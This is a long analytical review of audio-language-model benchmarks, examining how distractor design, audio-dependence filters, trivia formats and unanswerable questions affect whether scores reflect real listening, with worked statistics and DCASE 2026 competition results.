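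With the new options, noise pushed every LALM's accuracy to about chance or below, with the largest drop for Qwen2-Audio and the smallest for Audio Flamingo 2. OpenMU, which had trailed Llama 3 8B on the old options, overtook it on the new ones. The recordings and correct answers hadn't changed, so the old distractors must have obscured whatever OpenMU gained from its audio training. This is good evidence that the repair worked, at least for models that answer in the ordinary way.

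Newer models still find the benchmark hard. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists these scores with the recordings:

| Model | RUL-MuChoMusic |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 52.0% |

These scores are hard to interpret without a human score to compare them with. The models may process music poorly, or some of the "wrong" options may be true. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the options from a caption, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a recording. A track with a quick drumming rhythm could easily also have quarter notes on the bass drum. Zang and colleagues don't report having listeners check the new options. They used two text encoders to compare the distractors with the correct answers, and found them close in ordinary language but more spread out according to CLAP, a model trained on sounds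 paired with descriptions. CLAP compared only the words, so the result is little help in judging whether an option is false for a particular track.

### Choosing the option that looks least likely

A mean index of 0.861 leaves 13.9% of the probability for the correct answer, well below the 25% it would get if four options were equally likely. Zang and colleagues don't make clear whether the index for the new questions covers four options or all five. If it covers five, equal probabilities would give the correct answer 20%, and removing a distractor of average probability would raise its share from 13.9% to about 18%, still below 25%.

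So the text still contains information about the answer, because options that look less likely from the text alone are more often correct. A guesser who knew how the benchmark was made could ask Qwen 2.5 7B which option looks least likely and choose that one.

The average doesn't show how well this would work, because an option with 14% may or may not be the lowest of the four. The selection procedure allows a rough estimate. Suppose the correct answer is about as attractive to Qwen as a typical candidate, and the program keeps exactly the four most attractive of 48 candidates. The correct answer would then rank below all four distractors in 45 cases out of 49, or 92%. The real figure is probably much lower, since the program only approximates the top four, and some correct answers, like the sitar, are more attractive than any alternative.

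The trick may also work less well with other models. They scored near chance, but they should have scored clearly below it if they avoided the correct answers as strongly as Qwen did. However, Qwen 2.5 7B is freely available, so a guesser could use that.

Nobody seems to have published such a test on RUL-MuChoMusic. The closest precedent is in visual question answering, where researchers built a dataset, VQA-CP, in which the common answers in training are rare in the test, so that a model that had only learned the common answers would fail. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, wrote a program that ignored the pictures and guessed at random, giving more weight to answers that were rare in training. It got 83% of the yes-or-no questions and 49% of the number questions right, more than any published method in their comparison. An ordinary trained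 model went from 43% to 82% on the yes-or-no questions when they barred it from giving its top-ranked answer.

Ruling out the option that looks most likely without the audio helps most when there are two options, because only one is left. With four options, three are left, so the gain on RUL-MuChoMusic would depend on how often the correct answer is the one that looks least likely.

Some of the new questions may be answerable without even using a model's probabilities. In the bansuri example, all four distractors begin with "Bansuri flute" while the correct answer ends with it, so someone who has never heard of a bansuri could pick the correct answer as the odd one out.

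Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote MuChoMusic's correct answers and DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the new distractors, so a model could learn to tell them apart by style. Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *SUREON*, a benchmark of surgical videos. They showed three language models correct answers to other questions as examples of style, had each model write distractors, and mixed the results. They then removed questions that models could answer without the video. Finally, they trained a text-only guesser on the benchmark's training questions and kept swapping distractors in the remaining test questions until the guesser failed.

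Even so, GPT-5.1 scored 25.8% without the video and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.8%, against 14.6% for random guessing. With the video, they scored 46.8% and 52.2%. Distractors that prevent one model from guessing the answer evidently don't prevent a stronger one from doing so, so newer models may still guess answers in a benchmark whose distractors were chosen by a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024.

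Better distractors may be more useful in training. When Perez and colleagues trained the same model on the same number of questions with refined distractors instead of the original ones, its advantage from seeing the video rose from 8.7 to 16.8 points. Its blind score rose too, from 13.7% to 22.7%, perhaps because the test options had the same refined style.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, describe a check that would suit RUL-MuChoMusic. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions, options and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every question is tested on a model that wasn't trained on its answer. The result shows how well a model could guess by learning patterns in the benchmark's text, including any tendency for the correct answer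 to look unlikely.

An ordinary blind test can miss such habits completely. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which has questions about rooms and objects in videos, the text-only model Qwen2-7B gave the correct answer an average probability of 25.5% before this training and 39.1% after it. On MMStar, a picture benchmark whose questions were selected to require the image, the average rose from 24.2% to 29.5%. Before training, the two benchmarks looked about equally hard to answer from text alone. The procedure took 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, and it should take less time for RUL-MuChoMusic, which has far fewer.

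### More options

Kumar and colleagues took a simpler approach with MMAU-Pro and gave some questions as many as ten options. They tested the effect on 177 questions, each in a three-option and a ten-option version. The last two columns are corrected for guessing in the usual way.

| Model | Three options | Ten options | Three, corrected | Ten, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.4% | 37.8% | 27% | 31% |
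| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.5% | 38.9% | 15% | 32% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The scores fell by less than the loss of lucky guesses alone would predict, though Kumar and colleagues see the drop as proof that larger option sets reduce elimination and reliance on text. Audio Flamingo 3 should have dropped to about 34% even if the seven extra options had been no more plausible than the original wrong ones. With 177 questions, the differences between the corrected figures may be partly due to chance, and the three-option versions may have kept the hardest distractors. Neither model was tested without the recordings, so the results can't show whether the extra options made them listen more.

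Ten options make a score easier to interpret, because less of it comes from chance. They prevent a model from eliminating wrong answers by their wording only if the added distractors are plausible. A model that can rule out eight of ten options this way has the same 50% chance of guessing correctly as one that can rule out two of four. Most of MMAU-Pro's multiple-choice questions probably have fewer than ten options, since their average chance level is about 26%, roughly that of a four-option test.

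### Is MMAU-Pro hard to guess?

Kumar and colleagues also gave five text-only models the questions and options of MMAU-Pro. They report accuracy of 16–30%, down from the high 20s to low 40s on older benchmarks, and conclude that MMAU-Pro requires "genuine audio-grounded reasoning". Accuracies in their table range from 16.3% to 32.9%. Foo and colleagues found an average of 36.0% for eight LALMs without audio, where guessing gives 25.9%.

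Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of model. The text backbones of those eight LALMs averaged 29.5%, close to the 27.3% average of the five models that Kumar and colleagues tested. Most of the LALMs scored higher than their backbones even without audio. Audio Flamingo 3, for instance, scored 44.1%, compared with 31.2% for its backbone.

Model size also matters. The largest model in Kumar and colleagues' table has 12 billion parameters. Foo and colleagues included the text-only Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which scored 41.0%, so 30% isn't a ceiling for text-only models.

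The two teams also got very different results from the same models:

| Text-only model | Kumar and colleagues | Foo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 20.3% |

Both low scores are below chance, but good distractors are unlikely to be the reason, because each model did much better when the other team tested it. Prompts, refusals or scoring must account for most of the difference. Foo and colleagues scored the option that each reply named. Kumar and colleagues generally convert the reply and every option into vectors and count the option closest to the reply as the answer, so even a reply such as "I can't hear the recording" counts as a choice. If the text-only test used this method, its scores partly reflect which option most resembles a refusal.

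The 16.3% therefore shouldn't count as evidence that MMAU-Pro resists guessing. The best evidence against that claim is in the same paper. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the recordings with noise, Audio Flamingo 3's score fell only from 51.7% to 47.2% and Phi-4-Multimodal's from 38.7% to 34.9%, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's fell from 52.2% to 30.6%. These averages seem to include open-ended questions, which have no chance level, but the first two models' drops of under five points are still small for a benchmark that is supposed to require the sound. Expert-written distractors made MMAU-Pro harder, but some models can still get most of their score without the recordings.

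### Wrong answers taken from the music itself

Language models and experts both write distractors that reflect what they find plausible. *Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) avoids this by using a program to take the wrong answers from the piece itself. Their system, MusICA-MetaBench, reads a digital score, fills in question templates and computes the correct answers. For a question about the name of the fourth soprano note, the distractors are other notes that the sopranos sing. Recognising which notes occur in the piece isn't enough to answer, because all the options occur in it.

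Each question has five options, one of which is "none of the other options is correct". That option is right a fifth of the time, so a model can't safely ignore it, as it could if the option were always wrong.

Sourada and colleagues tried the system on ten chorales from the ChoraleBricks collection, presenting each piece as a recording, an image of the score or text notation. Two small Gemini models did much worse when given noise or nothing instead of the music, but they still scored above the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably because some notes and intervals in a piece occur more often than others. For example, neighbouring notes in a chorale often have the same length, so "1:1" is a good guess for the ratio of their lengths. Sourada and colleagues suggest using RUListening's method to choose harder distractors, but this might also let models find the right answer by picking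 the option that seems least likely.

On a second collection, ChoralSynth, models scored close to chance without the music. Eight models averaged 28% with the music, 20.1% with noise and 17% with no audio. The last figure may be too low because the prompt told the models to analyse a piece, and some refused to answer when they didn't receive one.

This result reveals little about listening, even though the distractors appear to have worked. The three best models scored 47–75% when they read the notation as text, but only 22–31% when they were given the recordings. On 100 questions, 22% is no better than guessing. Fair wrong answers prevent a model from scoring well without listening, but they can't give it the ability to hear an alto line inside a choir.

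### Faults that new distractors leave in place

Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is limited by the quality of its original questions and correct answers. The synthesizer question in the table above, for example, asks for a description of the sound, but its official answer is "Early 2010s". The original distractors described sounds, but DeepSeek-V3 wrote new ones to match the faulty answer. All the options are now dates, so a listener who hears saw-tooth waves has no option that describes them.

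The perceptual index can't detect a wrong answer key. Before the repair, that question had an index of 0.930, so it supposedly depended heavily on the music. The index was high because Qwen 2.5 7B gave little probability to the keyed answer, which didn't fit the question. Any wrong key has this effect, since a model that reasons well from the text will favor other answers.

Computing the answers from a score doesn't remove the problem either. Some ChoralSynth questions identify a voice by its label in the score, such as "Bassus Ch1-F4". Sourada and colleagues note that it may be impossible to tell from a recording of the whole choir which voice the label refers to.

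## What happens when questions answerable without audio are filtered out?

Researchers can delete the questions that models answer correctly without audio, instead of rewriting the wrong answer choices as Zang and colleagues did. They need a rule for deciding when a right answer is more than a lucky guess. A strict rule deletes many good questions, and a lenient one keeps many that are easy to guess.

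### Two right answers out of three

He and colleagues sorted their AudioMCQ training questions with a rule they call Audio-Contribution Filtering. A question counts as weakly dependent on the audio if at least two of three models (Audio Flamingo 2, R1-AQA and Kimi-Audio) answer it correctly when the audio is replaced with silence, and as strongly dependent otherwise. They also applied the rule to three benchmarks.

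The rule doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Suppose the text contains no clues and each of the three models guesses independently among four options. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × (1/4 × 1/4 × 3/4), or 9/64, and the chance that all three are right is 1/64. The rule would therefore mark 10/64, or about 16%, of valid questions as weak.

Luck marks a larger share of questions as weak on MMAR, because when three models guess between two options, at least two of them are right half of the time. If 17.1% of the questions have two options and the rest have four, luck alone would mark 21.5% as weak. The last column below estimates the share of each weak group that is due to luck, assuming that models either get an answer from the text or guess independently.

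| Benchmark | Marked weak | Expected if no question had clues | Part of the weak group due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU test-mini | 53.9% | 16% | 16% |
| MMSU | 35.7% | 16% | 33% |
| MMAR | 32.9% | 21.5% | 56% |

When a benchmark contains fewer clues, a larger share of the deleted questions are good ones. On MMAR, more than half of the questions marked weak may be fine. These estimates would change if the models tended to prefer the same answers. If all three models always gave the same answer, 25% of four-option questions would be marked weak by chance.

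The rule also misses questions that models can partly guess. If the wording rules out two of the four options, each model has a 50% chance of being right, and the question has a 50% chance of ending up in the strong group.

### Four right answers out of four

In *Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut*, Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) present AVUT, a benchmark of 11,609 questions about 2,662 YouTube videos in which sound plays a central part. They gave GPT-4o each multiple-choice question four times without the video, shifting the options by one place each time so that the right answer appeared once in every position. They deleted a question only if GPT-4o was right all four times, which makes lucky guesses matter much less.

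A random guesser gets all four tries right on one in 256 questions, on average. A model that always answers "A" is right on exactly one of the four tries, so position bias can't cause a question to be deleted. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the tries are independent.

| Chance of a right answer on each try | Deleted by two out of three | Deleted by four out of four |
|---|---|---|
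| 25% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 84% | 32% |
| 90% | 97% | 66% |

AVUT's rule keeps nearly all the valid questions, but it also keeps two thirds of those that a model can guess 75% of the time. In practice the four tries aren't independent, because the same model answers the same question each time. If GPT-4o favors one option, it may choose that option whatever order the options appear in. If that option happens to be correct, the rule deletes the question, even if GPT-4o had no good basis for choosing it.

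After the filtering, GPT-4o scored 25.32% on AVUT from the text alone and got only 1.89% of the questions right in all four orders. On Video-MME, an older video benchmark, the corresponding scores were 41.22% and 16.03%. But Yang and colleagues had also used GPT-4o to do the filtering, deleting the questions it got right four times, so the 1.89% mostly reflects how much its answers vary between runs. Testing a different model would have been better. One of their comparison figures also looks wrong, because GPT-4o's reported score on TemporalBench rises from 65.42% when it had to be right once to 73.57% when it had to be right four times.

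The filter checks whether a question needs the video, not whether it needs the sound. On the 1,734 human-written questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 78.34% with pictures and sound, 62.78% with pictures alone and 54.10% with sound alone.

### The four stages of ADQA-Bench

The most elaborate filter comes from DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), a yearly series of competitions. One of its 2026 tasks used only questions that are supposed to require the audio. He and colleagues, who organised it, built a hidden test set of 3,000 questions called ADQA-Bench and a development set of 1,607 questions on which teams could try out their systems. According to DCASE's *Audio-Dependent Question Answering*, the official task description, a small part of each set comes from MMAU, MMAR and MMSU, and people wrote the rest. Every question had to pass four stages:

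1. Silence test. Several LALMs answer with silence in place of the recording. The organisers delete the question if more than one model is right.
2. Perplexity test. A language model scores how predictable each option is, again with silent audio. The organisers delete the question if the right answer is the most predictable option.
3. Commonsense check. A text-only model receives the question and options. The organisers delete the question if it answers correctly from general knowledge.
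4. Human review. In two passes, reviewers check that the labelled answer fits the recording and that every distractor is plausible but wrong.

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a piece of text. For an option of *n* words, it is

PPL = [ *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ) ]^(−1/*n*)

where *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives to word *i* after reading the question and the words before it. (Models really work with tokens, which are often parts of words.) Suppose a question asks which animal is audible in a park. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, and "barking" after "dog" also 0.5. The product is 0.25, and the perplexity of "dog barking" is 2. If "goat" has a probability of 0.02 and "bleating" after "goat" has 0.5, the product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 10. The dog is the more predictable option, so if it is also the right answer, the question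 goes.

Unlike asking the model for an answer, this test can still be used on a model that would refuse to answer without a recording, because the model still assigns probabilities to the options. But an option can have a low perplexity just because it is a common phrase.

The first three stages all delete some good questions by chance. Suppose a four-option question has no clues in its text, three models take the silence test, and all the guesses are independent. The question has a 54/64 chance of surviving the silence test. It has a 3/4 chance of surviving the perplexity test, because each option is equally likely to be the most predictable. It also has a 3/4 chance of surviving the commonsense check if the organisers delete every question the text-only model gets right. The chance of surviving all three is 47%, so more than half of these good questions would be deleted before a person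 reviewed them.

The real loss may be smaller, because language models tend to have similar preferences and the same questions will often fail several stages. It may be larger, because He and colleagues don't state how many models they used in the silence test. Under the same rule, the test would delete 37% of flawless questions with five guessing models and 76% with ten.

The filter biases the benchmark towards surprising answers, which is a more serious problem than the wasted work of writing the deleted questions. Recordings made in parks contain far more dogs than goats, but a question about a barking dog can still be a good test of hearing. If the filter deletes it because a dog is the obvious choice, the remaining questions represent everyday sound less well, and a model's score on them predicts less accurately how it would do on ordinary recordings.

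### The obvious answer is never right

The perplexity test also creates a shortcut. In the questions that pass, the right answer is never the option the scoring model rates most predictable. Someone who knows this can rule out that option and guess among the other three, which raises the expected score without audio from 25% to 33.3%.

The commonsense check may leave a similar clue, because the right answer isn't the option the text-only model chose. When the two models favour different options, a guesser who crossed out both would have two left and be right half the time. Zang and colleagues' repaired music benchmark has the same weakness, since the right answer there tends to look unlikely.

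The trick is harder to use in practice because He and colleagues don't name the scoring model in their summary of the competition. A guesser would have to try likely candidates and hope that their preferences are similar to the scoring model's.

A model could also learn to avoid the obvious answer without anyone intending it. The official training questions come from the strongly dependent group, where at most one of the three filter models answered correctly without hearing the audio. The obvious answer is therefore wrong unusually often, so training on these questions rewards a model for avoiding it.

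### Can a newer model still guess?

*Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors* (Nam, 2026) tested Qwen3-Omni on questions from the training and development sets with the right recording, with empty audio, and with another question's recording. The model has 30 billion parameters and is newer than the three in Audio-Contribution Filtering.

| Audio given to Qwen3-Omni | Development set | Sample of training set |
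|---|---|---|
| Right recording | 65.90% | 89.33% |
| Empty audio | 30.93% | 57.21% |
| Recording from another question | 29.25% | 45.70% |

The training questions had all passed Audio-Contribution Filtering. At most one of the three filter models answered each question correctly in silence, so their average score in silence can't be higher than 33.3%. Qwen3-Omni scored 57.21% in silence. A filter evidently removes questions that its own models can guess, but may leave many that a newer model can guess. Qwen3-Omni may also have trained on the captions behind these questions, which would help to explain its 89.33% with the recordings. Filtering with the older models would not have revealed that advantage either.

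The four-stage filter worked much better. On the development set, where random guessing gives 25.46%, Qwen3-Omni scored only 30.93% without audio. That difference is too large to be luck on 1,607 questions, so the text still contains a few clues. With chance subtracted, Qwen3-Omni kept about 14% of its score without audio, compared with an average of 45% for the eight LALMs that Foo and colleagues tested on unfiltered MMAU. The extra stages probably explain part of the improvement. Human writing may also have helped, because people wrote most of the development questions, while a language model wrote the training questions from captions.

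Nam is more pessimistic and calls many of the development questions "highly prior-driven". Qwen3-Omni answered 1,059 of the development questions correctly with the recording, and it also answered 402 of those correctly without it. But random guessing would have got about 270 of the 1,059 right, so only about 130 of the 402 need another explanation.

A few questions with fewer than four options would explain why random guessing exceeds 25%, and about 30 with two options would be enough. He et al. suggest that option lengths and weak distractors are the cause, but neither affects the expected accuracy of random guessing.

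Neither the organisers' summary nor the DCASE results page reports how systems score on ADQA-Bench itself without audio. The development result is the closest substitute, although the organisers designed the final set to be harder. The organisers also promised a robustness score in the task description, based on how much a system's accuracy varies when the options change order, but neither source reports it.

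### The competition results

Fourteen teams entered 36 systems, all built on open models. The best scored 58.33% on ADQA-Bench, the median was 50.87% and the lowest was 31.87%. The best system under 10 billion parameters scored 57.30%. The table shows some of the entries.

| System | Base model | Development | ADQA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung-Ang University, combined | MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking and Qwen3-Omni | 70.50% | 58.33% |
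| Chung-Ang University, small | MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking | 69.63% | 57.30% |
| Nam, best entry | Qwen3-Omni | not given | 57.17% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, best entry | MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking | 67.70% | 57.03% |
| Organisers' baseline | Qwen3-Omni | 62.48% | 53.17% |
| Sogang University, best on development | MiMo-Audio-7B | 73.43% | 47.97% |

The organisers advise treating gaps of about one point as ties, so the top four systems are roughly level. They say in their summary that they ran the baselines only on the development set, but the results page lists 53.17% for Qwen3-Omni on the final set. If that figure is right, the best system beat Qwen3-Omni, an existing model used without further training, by about five points.

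Across the 30 entries with comparable scores, accuracy fell by an average of 11.91 points from the development set to the final set. Most of this drop probably comes from harder questions, because the organisers' own baseline also fell, by 9.31 points. The rest probably comes from teams fitting their systems too closely to the development set, which they had used to choose prompts, models and training settings.

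Sogang University's entry is a clear exception. Kim, Song and Park (2026), in *Task-Leaf Routed MiMo-Audio for DCASE 2026 Task 5*, sorted the development questions into 68 types, partly by recurring question templates, and chose the version of MiMo-Audio that did best on each type. At test time, a program used only the text of each new question to assign it a type. On questions about chords and harmony, this raised accuracy from 21.43% to 82.14%, but those percentages are consistent with only 28 questions. The system scored 73.43% on the development set, the highest of all, and 47.97% on ADQA-Bench. Another entry from the same team scored slightly better on ADQA-Bench, at 48.87%, despite scoring only 59.43% in development.

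Kim and colleagues had warned that their choices might not carry over. Their result also shows that, after filtering, a question's wording can still indicate which specialised model to use, even if it no longer reveals the answer.

### Did the best systems listen better?

The winning team, from Chung-Ang University, first tested the training questions with the matching audio and with silence, sorted them into six levels of difficulty and chose 12,800 out of 167,541. Because MOSS-Audio reportedly has a position bias, the team included 1.3 times as many questions with the answer at D as at each other position. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning. During the test, audio tools detected details such as who was speaking and what kind of place the recording came from, and passed the results to the model as text. The team combined answers across different orders of the options and,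 for the largest system, across two models.

Balancing the answer positions and combining answers from different option orders change how the model chooses an option, without improving what it detects in the recording. *Structured Audio Reasoning and Robust Multi-Sample Inference* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a fine-tuned version of MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking with and without voting, which means asking each question several times and taking the most common answer. The model scored 58.99% on the development set when asked once, and 62.79% when voting over eight replies, with the options reordered and some randomness in the replies. The model and the recordings were the same, so the gain of 3.8 points can't come from better listening. Voting can still make the score a fairer measure of listening, because a model may detect the right sound but choose the wrong option because it prefers that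 position.

Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for asking eight times with the options in the same order, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of reordering from that of asking several times. The benefit probably depends on the model too. When Nam shuffled the options once for Qwen3-Omni, its accuracy rose only from 65.90% to 66.27%.

The effect of training is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues taught their model to describe the relevant sound and then mark each option as supported, contradicted or unsupported. They left the audio encoder unchanged, so the model could only learn to use the encoder's output better, guess better or format its answers better. Their final system, which used voting, scored 62.79% on the development set. The team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences got 67.70% from the same base model without fine-tuning, by using a different prompt and presenting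 the options in five different orders. When that team fine-tuned the model, its score fell to 58.99%.

Nam fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on 4,738 training questions that the model had answered correctly only when given the right recording. Another 237 examples had no audio, and the model had to reply that it couldn't determine the answer. The best version trained this way scored 66.02% on the development set, two questions more than the untrained model's 65.90%. Its score rose to 67.27% when a language model interpreted unclear replies, but the untrained model's score doesn't include that step. Two more models trained the same way with different random seeds scored below the untrained model.

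Training corrected 130 errors but introduced 108 new ones, so the total number of correct answers rose by only 22. Nam also reports that the trained model can become less likely to give answers based on text and general knowledge, but its perception of the audio does not always improve.

The audio tools are the most likely of the winners' methods to have added information from the recording. For instance, a tool that separates speakers could help a model count them. However, He and colleagues note that no experiment isolates what the tools contributed. Running the winning system on ADQA-Bench with silence in place of the recordings, and with the tools switched off, would do much to settle the question.

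### The questions that every system missed

All 36 systems answered 110 of the 3,000 questions correctly, and all 36 missed another 233. Some of those 233 may be no harder than many other questions that the models couldn't answer. The systems are built on only six base models, and those with the same base may make the same guess. Six independent guessers would all miss 18% of four-option questions, while 36 would almost never all miss the same one.

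He et al. attribute the 233 to weaknesses that the base models share, and recommend better audio encoders and training. Wrong labels are another possible cause, because the automatic stages tend to keep mislabelled questions. Suppose the recording contains a barking dog, the answer key wrongly lists "goat", and the models guess "dog" without listening. The filter counts their guess as an error and keeps the question. If 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and the filter deletes 500 of the others, the share of wrong keys doubles from 3% to 6%.

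Only the human review can correct this, and the organisers don't report how many errors it found or how well people do on the finished test. Listeners who haven't seen the answer key could try the 233 questions. If their answers mostly matched the key, the errors would be the models', and if they agreed with each other on a different answer, the key would probably be wrong.

Listeners might also disagree about the right answer. A sample question in the task description asks when the first sound of a baby crying ends, with 1.9, 3.1, 4.8 and 6.0 seconds as the options. The text is little help in guessing the answer, so a question like this should pass the first three stages easily. But a baby may pause for breath and start again, and then the right answer depends on whether the listener counts one cry or two.

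## Do other question formats test listening more directly?

Some researchers have replaced the ordinary multiple-choice question instead of rewriting its distractors or filtering the question set. *AUDITA* uses trivia, in which a listener has to name a song, film, speaker or country from a recording.

### Trivia about sounds

*AUDITA* has 9,690 questions, and its recordings average 37 seconds. About a third of the questions come from OpenAQA and Clotho-AQA and serve as a comparison. People wrote the rest. For 4,138 of these, the researchers took clips from a quiz website that sorts recordings by type, and wrote a question to suit each type. Another 2,322 come from competitions that play a series of clips, beginning with an obscure passage and ending with the famous theme. *AUDITA* has a separate question for each clip.

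| | Free answers | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 32.13% | 60.16% |
| 18 models, average | 8.86% | 15.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.02% | 39.18% |
| GPT-4o | 14.87% | 34.89% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.87% | 18.89% |

The 8.86% is probably a mistake, since the 18 models' listed scores for free answers average 6.9%. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the 87 participants came from quiz communities and chose the category they felt most comfortable with, while the models were tested on every category.

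Asking the same question about many recordings makes it difficult to guess the answer from the text. For example, "What country is this national anthem from?" is paired with many different anthems, so the wording can't favour the right country for each one, and a model that always answers "France" will seldom be right.

The blind test in *AUDITA* can't confirm this, because its score of 1.29% with options probably reflects refusals and replies that named no option. Without options, the models scored 0.0001%. One right answer in 9,690 would be 0.01%, so that figure may be a proportion rather than a percentage. Even one right answer is too few if the test covered the whole benchmark, which includes 323 questions from Clotho-AQA. About two thirds of Clotho-AQA's questions take yes or no, so a model that guessed would get about a hundred of the 323 right.

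The same problem probably lowered the scores with the recordings, since 16 of the 18 models scored below the 25% expected by chance. *AUDITA* suggests that attractive distractors could be the cause instead, and gives an example in which a model chose Superman when the answer was Batman and the other options were Spider-Man and Iron Man. But a model that can't identify the film has no reason to prefer Superman to Batman, so it should pick Batman about a quarter of the time.

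The scores on the borrowed questions also suggest format failures. *AUDITA* criticises questions of this kind as easy to answer without listening, yet the models averaged only 20.59% on them with options, against 74.30% for people. *AUDITA* shows that the models' choices were spread fairly evenly over the four positions, which is evidence against position bias but not against replies that named no option.

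Trivia questions test knowledge as well as listening, since even someone with perfect hearing can't name Bolivia's anthem without having heard it before. The human participants missed about two thirds of the questions in the free-answer format, though they presumably heard the recordings well enough.

*AUDITA* classes 78.23% of the models' errors as knowledge-based, meaning that the model failed both with the recording and with a transcript. But poor listening would produce the same pattern on instrumental music, where a transcript contains nothing useful. The percentage therefore can't separate missing knowledge from poor listening, an overlap that *AUDITA* acknowledges.

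### What item response theory adds

Accuracy treats all questions alike, whereas item response theory takes each question's difficulty and discrimination into account. In the version that *AUDITA* uses, the probability of a right answer to question *i* is

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ᵢ(*θ* − *b*ᵢ)))

where *θ* is ability, *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty and *a*ᵢ is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The larger *a*ᵢ is, the more sharply the probability rises with ability around that point.

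On free-form answers, people have an estimated ability of about 0.05 and models about −2.91. At these abilities, people would correctly answer a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 51% of the time, and models 5% of the time.

The method is useful here because the participants answered different questions. Someone who got half of a hard set right may know more than someone who got two thirds of an easy set right, and the method can account for that. It can also identify questions with low discrimination. Two of the ten worst in *AUDITA* ask which language is spoken in a clip.

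But the data behind the estimates include only 1,517 human attempts, so at least 84% of the questions have no human answer. The formula also lets the probability of success fall to zero, although someone guessing among four options should be right a quarter of the time. Test designers often add a minimum to account for guessing, but this formula has none. The calculation also treats a model's declining to answer as low ability.

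A question can also be hard without depending on the audio. "Who composed *Wozzeck*?" is hard for most people with any recording, while "Is a dog barking?" is easy but requires the recording. Item response theory can't separate these two kinds of question unless the data include answers given without the audio.

### Is removing the options enough?

Without answer options, a model can't eliminate wrong options or choose the longest one. It can still give a plausible answer without listening, and whether that earns credit depends on the scoring.

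On MMAU-Pro's open-ended questions, models scored slightly higher without the recordings (67.9%) than with them (66.0%). Foo and colleagues graded the answers with the benchmark's own judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model that can't check them against the sound. On a question about how the music creates its mood, a reply about a slow tempo and soft strings may resemble the reference answer closely enough to pass. *AUDITA*'s free answers are mostly names, which are much harder to guess. A judge can also be too strict, as the open-ended tests of post-trained models suggested.

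*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that checks answers for any claim the evidence doesn't support, even if the main answer is right. Another model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, wrote the benchmark's 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips, and built many of them on a false premise. One question is how many times a cat meows in a recording that contains only a doorbell. A model that answers "twice" has accepted the premise without checking it.

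Half of the questions are about the recording itself, and the other half are about related facts. Gemini 3.7 Flash made unsupported claims in 36.5% of its replies, and Qwen2.5-Omni in 36.1%. On questions about the content of music and everyday sounds, all ten models made unsupported claims in more than half of their replies.

Some of these claims seem to come from the text prior. Soi and colleagues computed each model's next-word scores with and without the audio, then subtracted a share of the no-audio scores from the scores with audio. This penalises words that the model would have chosen without the audio. The method reduced Kimi-Audio's rate of unsupported claims from 50.5% to 32.8% and MiMo-Audio's from 74.8% to 56.0%, but hardly changed Qwen2.5-Omni's.

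The judge accepts an admission of uncertainty, so a model can have a low rate without listening well. A model that always replied "I can't tell" would have a perfect score. Qwen2.5-Omni declined to answer about three quarters of the factual questions on speech and everyday sounds, which helps to explain its good result. The judge also works from a written description of each clip, so it may penalise a model for mentioning a real sound that the description omits.

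### Questions with no valid answer

A model that guesses from the text should have trouble recognising that none of the options fits. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, alter ordinary questions in three ways to test this:

- Missing answer: the recording contains a dog, but the options are a cat, a bird, a lion, a frog and "None of the above".
- Mismatched options: the question asks which instrument is playing, but the options are moods, plus "None of the above".
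- Unanswerable question: the recording contains a barking dog, and the question asks what colour the dog is.

They count an altered question only if the model got the original right, so that a failure to recognise the sound doesn't affect the result. The table gives the scores on animal sounds.

| Model | Original | Missing answer | Mismatched options | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
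| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 86.1% | 51.0% | 86.1% | 80.0% |

Only the missing-answer questions require listening. A reader can tell from the text alone that "happy" isn't an instrument and that a recording doesn't reveal a dog's colour. Three of the four models did worst on the missing-answer questions, which is consistent with this difference.

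Even there, a low score doesn't mean the model failed to hear the dog, because it had already identified the dog in the original question. When Kuan and Lee told Qwen2.5-Omni to reason first about whether the question could be answered, its score on missing answers rose from 20.5% to 59.1%. The recordings hadn't changed, so much of the problem must be a habit of choosing one of the named animals.

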